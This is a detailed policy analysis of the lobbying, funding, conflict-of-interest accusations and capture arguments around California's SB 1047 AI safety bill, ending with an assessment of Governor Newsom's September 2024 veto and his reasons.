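Y Combinator lobbied against the bill mainly through its network of founders, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024). Lowe, its head of public policy, identified Y Combinator companies that the bill might affect and asked them to contact the Assembly Judiciary Committee. In late July he invited every AI founder living in Wiener's district to an event at Y Combinator's headquarters. More than 100 came, as did Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Lowe then wrote a memo about the founders' concerns and had it distributed in Sacramento, stressing that most of them were Wiener's constituents. He also persuaded Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, to ask Newsom on 26 September to veto the bill.

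Lowe had called the June letter a "grassroots" effort that founders produced in less than 48 hours. The founders may well have been sincere, but a professional lobbyist was organising them. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed SB 1047, told Bloomberg that she had never seen start-ups as a community join large technology companies in fighting a bill.

Andreessen Horowitz appealed more to the public. Midha ended his podcast interview by urging Californians to read the bill, call their Assembly members and post about it on Twitter. The firm also published an open letter and, according to Lovely, hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Wiener complained in July about a campaign website, and the Chamber of Progress launched an online petition. But Wiener told Goldman that some of the industry lobbyists hired to work on the bill were "excellent" and had suggested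 amendments that he accepted.

Some apparently separate letters shared the same wording. In June, a coalition including the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) warned of "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation, harm California's economy". NVCA (2024), the national venture capital association, used the same words in August. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto had 228 signatories, headed by Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez. It warned of a "downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but also on small businesses, and Goldman quotes the same phrase from Andreessen Horowitz's open letter. Legislators who received these letters were getting fewer independent assessments than the number of signatories suggested, although campaigns often circulate drafts and people who sign one can agree with every word.

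Well-known researchers gave the campaign scientific authority. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. CalChamber promoted Li's article to its members in August, alongside a letter from academics and one from Lofgren.

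### The letters from Congress

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represented a district in the San Francisco Bay Area. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August, arguing that the science of AI safety was too immature for legal duties and that the bill neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She liked its whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing, but wanted the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

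Wiener answered four days later that California deals with such subjects in separate bills, which was a good reply to the charge of neglect. About 30 other AI bills were still before the legislature, including several on deepfakes and one on discrimination, and he noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. On the maturity of the science, he pointed to draft federal guidance on dangerous models and argued that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never act.

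Lofgren also wrote in her letter, incorrectly, that the bill required companies to follow voluntary federal guidance, which she said did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told Lovely that the guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The bill only required developers to take such guidance into account. But Wiener had acknowledged that the guidance was not final.

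Eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, then wrote to Newsom on 15 August, asking him to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker from San Francisco, followed with a statement calling the bill "ill informed". Wiener was a prominent Democrat from the same city, so Pelosi's opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject his bill.

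Opponents then cited one another. Pelosi relied on Li and the eight members of Congress. OpenAI cited Pelosi, Lofgren and the eight members, and the NetChoice coalition also quoted the eight members. Each new endorsement had political weight but usually repeated an existing argument and added little evidence.

### Splits in the industry

AI companies disagreed about the bill. In late August Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, endorsed it on X. Pluribus News calls the endorsement tepid, but it was valuable to the sponsors because Musk was a prominent critic of Democratic regulation. He was also connected to them through Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI. Anthropic had meanwhile moved from conditional opposition to cautious approval.

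More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Lovely, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier in the year, told CalMatters that companies under commercial pressure could not be trusted to follow their own safety procedures.

Academic opinion was just as divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, supported the bill, while Li, Ng and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Some critics agreed with the bill's purpose but disagreed with how it was written. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, told Goldman that he supported making developers more accountable, but objected that a covered model might come from a public body or a research collaboration, not only from a large company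 with a product to sell.

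## Who paid for each side of the SB 1047 fight, and the accusations of capture

Each side accused the other of buying influence, and each could cite a sum of about $10 million, though neither sum measures what anyone spent on SB 1047. Supporters of the bill could cite Google's lobbying expenses for the summer of 2024, and opponents could cite one foundation's grants to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

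### Reported lobbying in 2024

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the last three months of the fight. That was the largest quarterly total from any employer in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (CalMatters, 2026) describes about $10 million of Google's 2024 spending as money "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism".

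Nearly all of Google's lobbying spending in the quarter concerned journalism. Google paid $7 million to a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. The two groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for news. That left about $1 million for everything else in the quarter, and Google's disclosure listed more than 30 bills. The company had spent about $522,000 on all its California lobbying in the first half of the year. Google's reported spending on fighting SB 1047 up to September therefore could not have exceeded about $1.5 million, and was probably much lower.

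Wiener had the same impression. He told LAist that Google's effort against his bill in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that most of it took place online.

The other known figures are smaller still:

| Employer | Reported California lobbying | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.7 million, July to September 2024 | $9.75 million went to two associations |
| CCIA | Nearly $7.4 million, all of 2024 | $7 million came from Google |
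| Amazon | More than $918,000, July to September 2024 | Its highest quarter on record |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000, July to September 2024 | Also opposed the journalism bills |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000, all of 2024 | Its first year of lobbying in the state |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Less than $300,000, all of 2024 | Inferred from its record of $300,000 in 2025 |
| Anthropic | None reported for 2024 | First reported expenses in 2025 |

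The AI companies spent modestly on direct lobbying by Sacramento's standards. All employers reported about $540 million in lobbying spending for the year, according to CalMatters (2025), and one oil industry association reported $17.3 million. The amounts are also a poor guide to influence. Anthropic reported no spending, yet Wiener adopted several of the amendments it had requested by letter.

The bill's three sponsors do not appear in CalMatters' lists of large spenders and technology companies, so their resources are easier to judge from their donors. Much larger sums entered the dispute from 2025, when Meta put $20 million into its own political committee. On the other side, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

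### Gaps in the disclosures

California requires organisations that hire lobbyists to report their total spending every quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill. They also do not have to name the officials their lobbyists met or say which lobbyist worked on which bill. Watchdogs in Brussels could at least count the Commission's meetings with industry, but nobody can do the same for SB 1047.

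Adding up the totals can also overstate spending. Google reported the $7 million when it paid CCIA, and CCIA reported the same money when it spent it on advertising, so adding the two entries in the table above counts it twice. CCIA ordinarily spends far less on lobbying. It spent $60,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills*. The 2024 figure therefore reflects a campaign that Google paid for, and most of CCIA's other members may have contributed nothing to it.

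The lobbying totals leave out other kinds of spending. General grants to think tanks and universities usually don't count as lobbying, even if the recipients later write letters about a bill. Campaign contributions appear in separate records, as do "behested payments", which are donations a company makes to a nonprofit at an official's request. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, worth $1.245 million in total, at the request of officials including Newsom. A spokesperson for the governor told CalMatters that such payments do not influence state decisions. Google made one of $10,000 in June 2025 at the request of Wiener. It had fought his SB 1047 the year before, so a single donation is weak evidence of an alliance.

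### Donations, lobbyists and polls

On 13 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, Google gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. That was more than a third of what it had given to state campaigns since January. The legislators had voted on the bill two weeks earlier, so the money cannot have bought those votes, but legislators who expect donations every year may consider the donor's wishes when voting.

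The members of Congress who opposed the bill had longer-standing financial ties to the industry. Garrison Lovely examined the 20 largest career contributors to Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna in The American Prospect. He found that the three had received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies whose industry groups opposed the bill. Google and its employees gave nearly $1 million of this. Lofgren's daughter works on Google's legal team. Nancy Pelosi's household owned shares and options in four large technology companies, including Nvidia and Google, worth at least $16 million and possibly as much as $80 million.

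These ties are a reason to read the politicians' letters sceptically, but they don't show that money prompted the letters. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented parts of Silicon Valley, where technology companies and their employees are bound to be among the largest donors. Most of the money also predates SB 1047. Lovely's figures would be stronger evidence if they were compared with those for California Democrats who received similar sums and stayed silent.

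Access to the governor mattered more, because only he could stop the bill after it had passed. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto, according to a Fast Company report cited by The American Prospect. Kinney was a close friend whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, in its first formal lobbying in California. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, says that the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021, "apparently lobbied against the bill". The blog's account relies on anonymous supporters, and its author admits to not fully understanding why Conway objected.

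Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of small companies, or "little tech". Both had invested in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. They therefore had a stake in large developers that the bill might cover as well as in start-ups that it would not. After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?", according to Fortune (2024).

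Both sides also paid for opinion polls. The California Chamber of Commerce asked more than 1,000 people about a law under which "small startup companies" might face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". After hearing this, 46% opposed the bill and 28% supported it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned a poll in May that found 77% support. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59% and 70% support in three surveys over the summer.

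The Chamber's question was misleading, since it did not mention the $100 million threshold and described the bill as a burden on small start-ups. The best evidence comes from a poll whose wording supporters and opponents agreed on. According to Astral Codex Ten, it found 62% in favour and 25% against. Most respondents had presumably never heard of the bill before the interview, so even this result is better evidence of a general wish for AI safety rules than of support for this bill.

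### The sponsors' donors

The Center for AI Safety got its money largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. By the time of the dispute, the centre had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan of Y Combinator dismissed a list of the bill's supporters, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, as "EA just doing EA things".

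The centre is a charity, and American charities can do only limited lobbying, so the $10 million was not a lobbying budget. The limit was partly why the centre created a separate Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the fund's policy counsel, said in a podcast that policymakers including Wiener had been asking for help and that the new organisation could do "more direct policy work". Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and asked the fund and the other sponsors to help fill in the details.

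The idea of a single donor network fits the other two sponsors less well. Economic Security California Action belongs to a progressive group, Economic Security Project Action, according to InfluenceWatch. Its main interest was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who cannot afford commercial AI training. Wiener's bill combined this plan with the safety rules. Teenagers founded Encode Justice to give young people a voice in AI policy.

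Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, noted in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, one of Wiener's main causes. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills, which became law in 2021. Ball concluded that this long relationship made Wiener's position on AI unsurprising.

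The grants show that Wiener and the foundation had allies in common. They are weak evidence that he took up AI safety in return, because he would have had reason to work with a housing group whoever paid for it. He also had another route to the subject through San Francisco, which he represents. He attended discussion evenings there with AI researchers and entrepreneurs, and was talking to people about AI safety by March 2023, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*.

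Opponents also had a network in Washington. According to a Politico article quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated federal campaign against strict AI rules, and its participants included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Donors on both sides funded organisations that worked on many policies, and no public record shows how much of that money went to each bill.

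### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most specific accusation concerned Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He began publicly defending SB 1047 shortly after its introduction and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July 2024. Two weeks later, Gray Swan announced its launch. Hendrycks had co-founded the company, which sold tools for testing and securing AI models.

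Brandon Gorrell described the conflict of interest on 19 July in Pirate Wires (2024), an online publication critical of the bill. SB 1047 would require developers to test their models and hire outside auditors. Gray Swan could sell them what they needed, so Hendrycks might profit from a market that his organisation had helped create. He might also gain influence over the industry if Gray Swan's tests became the accepted standard for a safe model.

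Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would resemble those of an accounting firm such as PwC, and that the auditor would check whether a developer had run the tests it promised without judging whether they were good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any effort to do so. Gorrell objected that the auditor would still need test results to examine, and that Shade, a Gray Swan product, could produce them.

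Responding in a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047 and said its products "are not and will not be designed" to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. To avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values the stake at about $20 million.

Gorrell was right that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. Developers subject to the bill would have needed safety tests regardless of who audited them, and Gray Swan sold safety tests. The company was also still working out of public view when Hendrycks testified, so legislators had little chance to take his stake into account. But the size of the potential gain is doubtful, because no known model met the bill's conditions and only a handful of companies were likely to train one soon. Gray Swan also had some demand without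 the law, having already won a contract of about £129,000 from the British government. And it was an Assembly committee that made the audits compulsory in June.

Hendrycks sold or gave away his stake a month before the final votes, which removed his financial reason to want the bill, and he kept supporting it. This makes money an unlikely explanation for his views, though it doesn't excuse the earlier conflict of interest.

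Hendrycks's work for xAI gave critics another reason for suspicion when Musk endorsed the bill. TIME reports that Hendrycks held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. The bill was also unlikely to be a favour to xAI, because the company was training large models and would probably have had to comply with it.

### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture means that a law or regulator comes to serve a private interest instead of the public. The idea is usually associated with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. The typical example is a licence that only large firms can afford. But a company can also capture a regulator by getting it to adopt rules so weak that they hardly constrain anyone.

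SB 1047's opponents accused its supporters of the first kind of capture, while the supporters accused the companies of the second. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the investors' opposition was largely "dollar sign related". On this view, companies were spending money to avoid liability for a possible disaster.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals over others. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews as a way for companies to achieve this. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research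 in 10. The interviews offer informed opinions about how capture might work, but they cannot settle whether it happened in a particular case.

Three kinds of evidence would help assess the accusations of capture over SB 1047: whether the bill would have hurt its supporters' competitors more than the supporters, who had access to the people deciding, and whether the text changed to match someone's requests. None of these is enough alone. Lawmakers need to talk to people who understand the technology, and a company can ask for a change that improves a bill. A convincing case for capture also has to show that the public lost something.

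### The charge against the supporters

SB 1047 would have done little to keep out small competitors, because its $100 million cost condition exempted their models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill created no state licensing regime and no "exorbitant costs for startups". The committee favoured the bill, but its description matches the bill's text.

A more plausible version of the accusation concerns companies that release their models for anyone to download. These companies cannot recall copies or control how people modify them, so liability for misuse would have worried them more than it worried developers of closed models such as Anthropic. Ball predicted "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI". Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so they stood to gain if a law weakened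 its open competitors.

But OpenAI and Google, which kept their best models closed, would also have gained from this, and they opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten takes their opposition as proof that the charge of capture by large AI companies was "exactly wrong". Their opposition does refute the claim that the biggest companies were behind the bill, but a smaller group of donors and companies may still have wanted it for their own benefit. Anthropic is a weak candidate, because it declined to support the bill until Wiener had amended it.

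The charge is much stronger on access. The Action Fund gave Wiener technical advice while he was writing the bill, a closer role than any opponent had. Gorrell and Ball both say the fund drafted the bill "in all but name". Calvin says the fund advised, and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on everything in the bill. The sponsors certainly helped to set the agenda, and the bill's focus on catastrophes matches their priorities. Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected discrimination and deepfakes resembles the experts' worry about rules that favour some goals over others. However, the experts were talking about companies that shape the rules they will have to follow, and the Action Fund was an advocacy group with no models to regulate.

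The sponsors also ended up with a weaker bill. Earlier in 2024, the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to Ball. SB 1047 began with a compute threshold a thousand times higher, and Wiener later added the cost condition, dropped the new regulator and limited the penalties available before harm occurred. If the donor network had captured the process, it should have been able to prevent at least some of these changes.

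Anthropic's requests most clearly match changes in the bill's text. Of the nine changes it asked for in July, Wiener made four and part of two others. Most of them lightened the duties or the enforcement for every covered developer, including Anthropic's competitors, so they look more like a weakening of the rule than a barrier to competitors. One rejected request, to remove the identity checks on cloud customers, may also have served Amazon, a large cloud company and a major investor in Anthropic. The checks worried Amazon, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. Of the changes Wiener accepted, the public lost little from the removal of the perjury clause, but the limits on penalties before harm occurred made it safer for a company to neglect its tests.

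The accusation continued after the bill failed. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI each suggested that some safety groups were serving themselves or hidden billionaire backers.

### The charge against the opponents

Meta, Google and OpenAI had an interest in stopping SB 1047 because each was likely to train a covered model within a few years. A veto would also have spared their largest competitors, so they stood to gain more from avoiding costs and liability than from an advantage over rivals. Their investors indirectly shared this interest.

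The opponents also had good access, especially to Newsom. Those who knew him personally may have persuaded him, or may only have told him what he already thought. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, who had previously worked at Google, told Pluribus News that he expected a veto because Newsom considered the technology industry "a crown jewel of California's economy". If Newsom did hold that view, opponents would have needed to lobby him much less.

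Sincere disagreement also complicates the case. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* is critical of the opposition's conflicts of interest but reports that many start-up founders at a party celebrating the veto were genuinely worried about open-source AI. They may have got these worries from Andreessen Horowitz's campaign. If so, the firm influenced them through argument, some of it misleading, and didn't need to pay them.

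In the same session, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fining social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. The Senate Appropriations Committee advanced his bill with lower fines and a legal test that was harder to meet. The amendments "hewed closely to Meta's recommendations", according to Pluribus News. Lowenthal said they had completely changed the bill's intent, and he withdrew it. Amendments that match a company's recommendations and, according to the bill's author, defeat its purpose are much better evidence of capture than a spending total.

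No equally direct evidence ties Meta, Google or OpenAI to the amendments to SB 1047. Wiener removed the threat of perjury charges, which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked, but Anthropic and others had also objected to it. Most opponents wanted no bill at all, so their letters are better compared with Newsom's veto message than with the amendments.

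## Newsom's veto of SB 1047, September 2024

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline, and gave his reasons in a letter to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed with the bill's opponents that compute was the wrong test, but he rejected the NetChoice coalition's argument that the dangers were theoretical and OpenAI's argument that they should be left to the federal government. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He did not mention open-weight models, start-ups or developers' liability, which had taken up much of the opponents' letters.

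### Small models and false security

Newsom thought the main question was whether a threshold should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's "actual risks". He objected to the first approach because "smaller, specialized models" might be at least as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. A law covering only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

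Newsom had good reason to worry about small models. Distillation can make them more capable than their training compute suggests, and President Biden's executive order had set the compute threshold for biological models at one-thousandth of the general threshold.

But Biden's order also shows that a legislature can deal with this problem by adding a second test. SB 1047 had one, a comparable-performance test, until Wiener removed it in June. By September Newsom could no longer amend the bill, but he could have signed it and asked the legislature to extend it the following year.

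With extra criteria, Newsom would have had to accept duties for some small developers, whom the high threshold was mainly meant to protect. At the earlier estimate of $139 million for 10^26 operations, a model at the biological threshold costs about $139,000 to train, which a university laboratory might be able to afford.

Supporters of the bill did not believe that Newsom wanted it to cover small models. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* puts the number of people who opposed the bill because it spared small models at "zero". That is nearly right, because even the California Chamber of Commerce, which had complained about small malicious models, did not ask for a broader bill.

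Newsom's claim about a false sense of security is weaker. It depends on people mistaking a law about the largest models for protection against all models, and he offered no evidence that they would. The veto also left the public relying on companies' voluntary promises, which can create a false sense of security too.

Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms can both be true if the bill covered developers of harmless large models but not developers of dangerous small ones. This is the most coherent reading of Newsom's veto letter, and it makes the choice of test for coverage more important than the level of the threshold.

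### Uses and settings

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

This misdescribes the bill, which put its duties on the model's developer and did not regulate individual functions. A shop using a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties. However, the developer would have had the same duties whether it sold the model to shops or to power companies, which may be what Newsom meant.

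How much the setting matters depends on the danger. If a hospital's software misreads patient records, the harm comes from using an unreliable system for a sensitive task. A small model can cause that harm as easily as a large one, so a test based on use works well. SB 1047 instead addressed the danger that somebody might use a capable model to make a weapon or attack infrastructure. Astral Codex Ten imagines a terrorist group fine-tuning a model that Meta has released, and asks whether the group would obey California's rules on use. In that case, only the developer could have prevented the harm, by testing the model before release.

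SB 1047 did not need to cover the first kind of danger, because other laws already addressed it. Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on subjects such as deepfakes and the use of AI in decisions about health insurance, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

Rules based on use could also be harder on small companies. Mowshowitz, commenting on the veto letter, expected them to become a growing list of things that every business using AI must do or prevent. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared this fear. He pointed out that an order from Newsom already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

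### Evidence before duties

Newsom agreed with Wiener that companies must adopt safety protocols and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently a study of how AI capabilities and risks were developing. He cited work by the federal AI Safety Institute and by his own administration, which was assessing threats to California's infrastructure.

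There is a good case for this position. As far as anyone knew, no model yet fell under the bill, so there was little experience to base duties on, and waiting a year would have done little harm if a law followed. SB 1047 also went beyond the light duties that Heim and Koessler consider suitable for a test as crude as a compute threshold. A governor could reasonably accept that such a threshold should trigger a duty to notify the state, but not requirements for outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

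The main difficulty with testing for "actual risks" is deciding which models to test. Testing all of them would burden thousands of small developers, and a regulator cannot use test results to identify the dangerous ones before anyone has tested them. A compute threshold gives the regulator a short list to start with. SB 1047 would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, because it would have required developers to test their largest models and publish their protocols and audit reports.

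SB 1047's threshold did more than select models for testing, however. The Assembly committee had removed the early exemption, so a company whose tests found nothing alarming would still have needed a full protocol and an audit. Restoring an exemption, but basing it on test results, would have answered much of Newsom's criticism while keeping the threshold.

### The campaigns aimed at the governor

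Opponents began writing to Newsom before the legislature had finished. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him to veto the bill, which it called "premature" (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, also wanted a veto. The Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

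More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers, including Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also sent letters supporting the bill. The sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists several large unions and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies as supporters too. By the sponsors' count, over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition.

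The entertainers brought publicity but little expertise. Ball wrote that some of the actors dismissed the risk of catastrophe but supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. The AI company employees were better placed to judge whether developers could carry out the bill's tests.

Both sides also sent Newsom polls:

| Poll | Commissioned by | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters in California | 28% for, 46% against |
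| YouGov, 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor's parent group | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), 13–14 September | AIPI, with wording agreed with Ball | 1,018 likely voters in California | 62% for, 25% against |

Question wording explains much of the difference. The Chamber's misleading question stressed fines, while YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) told respondents that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if tests showed that a system could help shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gave arguments from both sides and still found majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

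The polls also differed on whether California should act. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the memo on the Chamber's poll, 51% preferred federal policy and 25% state policy. AIPI asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act, and 47% said yes, against 34% who wanted only federal rules. AIPI's question was closer to Newsom's actual choice, since no comparable federal law was in prospect. But few voters were likely to base their vote for governor on this bill, so he could veto it with little electoral risk.

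### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The reason Newsom emphasised in his veto letter was probably not the decisive one. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that on 17 September he told a Salesforce conference he feared a "chilling effect" on AI development. Twelve days later, he objected in the letter that the bill left small models out. Wiener told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was in the legislature. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered amendments to a bill on driverless trucks before vetoing it the same weekend as SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold.

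Newsom had just signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI, including small ones, to publish information about their training data. This counts in his favour because it shows he was willing to regulate small developers, at least lightly.

#### Conviction and the state's economy

A broader belief that regulation can hold back useful technology fits his record better. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) traces this belief to his time as a businessman and as mayor of San Francisco. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he criticised governments for adopting new technology too slowly. He also vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks in 2023 and 2024. But in 2024 he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of two tech industry groups, the Chamber of Progress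 and NetChoice.

Newsom's concern for California's economy is his best documented motive. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at the Salesforce conference, and he began the argument in his veto letter by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (Politico, 2024, reposted on a blog) adds that the state budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents. The technology industry's booms and busts had recently helped turn a large surplus into a deficit.

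Mowshowitz looked in share prices for signs that the bill threatened that income. On the day of Newsom's "chilling effect" remark, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, but he found no substantial movement in technology shares then or after the veto. This is some evidence that investors in large companies expected little harm from the bill, but it doesn't cover OpenAI or start-ups, whose shares did not trade publicly.

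#### Donors and industry pressure

Newsom had close personal and financial ties to the industry. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his oldest child, and Google's founders were on the guest list for his wedding. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. One of those donors, the investor Ron Conway, also held stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

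These ties gave opponents access, but no published record shows what they asked Newsom or how he answered. The recall donations predate the bill by three years, and most of the donors on the newspaper's list have no known position on it. Politico notes that Conway had supported Wiener too. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that a decision like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, access in the final days may have mattered more than the donations.

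#### Senior Democrats and national ambition

Zoe Lofgren wrote to Newsom and to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, and before a key vote she personally urged state legislators to reject the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, had publicly opposed it in August. According to Politico, many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

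Newsom's letter shares some wording with an earlier letter from Lofgren and seven other members of Congress. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they had called methods for managing AI risks "still in their infancy" and complained that the bill neglected "demonstrable" risks. Newsom wrote of "a technology still in its infancy" and guarding against "demonstrable risks". Both phrases are common, so this does not prove that he borrowed them. His reasons differed from Pelosi's. She thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), whereas he had criticised the bill for leaving small models out.

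The evidence that national ambition motivated the veto is mostly inference. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be frightening for a future presidential candidate. But Kamala Harris was already the Democratic nominee for 2024, so any presidential campaign by Newsom was years away, and the national poll suggested that signing the bill would have been popular. Ambition could explain either a veto or a signature, depending on whether he cared more about donors or voters.

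Newsom's concern for the economy and general dislike of broad technology rules best explain the veto. He expressed both before deciding, and they fit his willingness to sign narrower bills that he considered "more surgical". Donors and senior Democrats probably made the veto easier, but he might well have vetoed the bill without them.

### The expert group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails" and study the capabilities and risks of frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He also told the state's emergency services office to extend its AI risk assessments from energy to water and communications.

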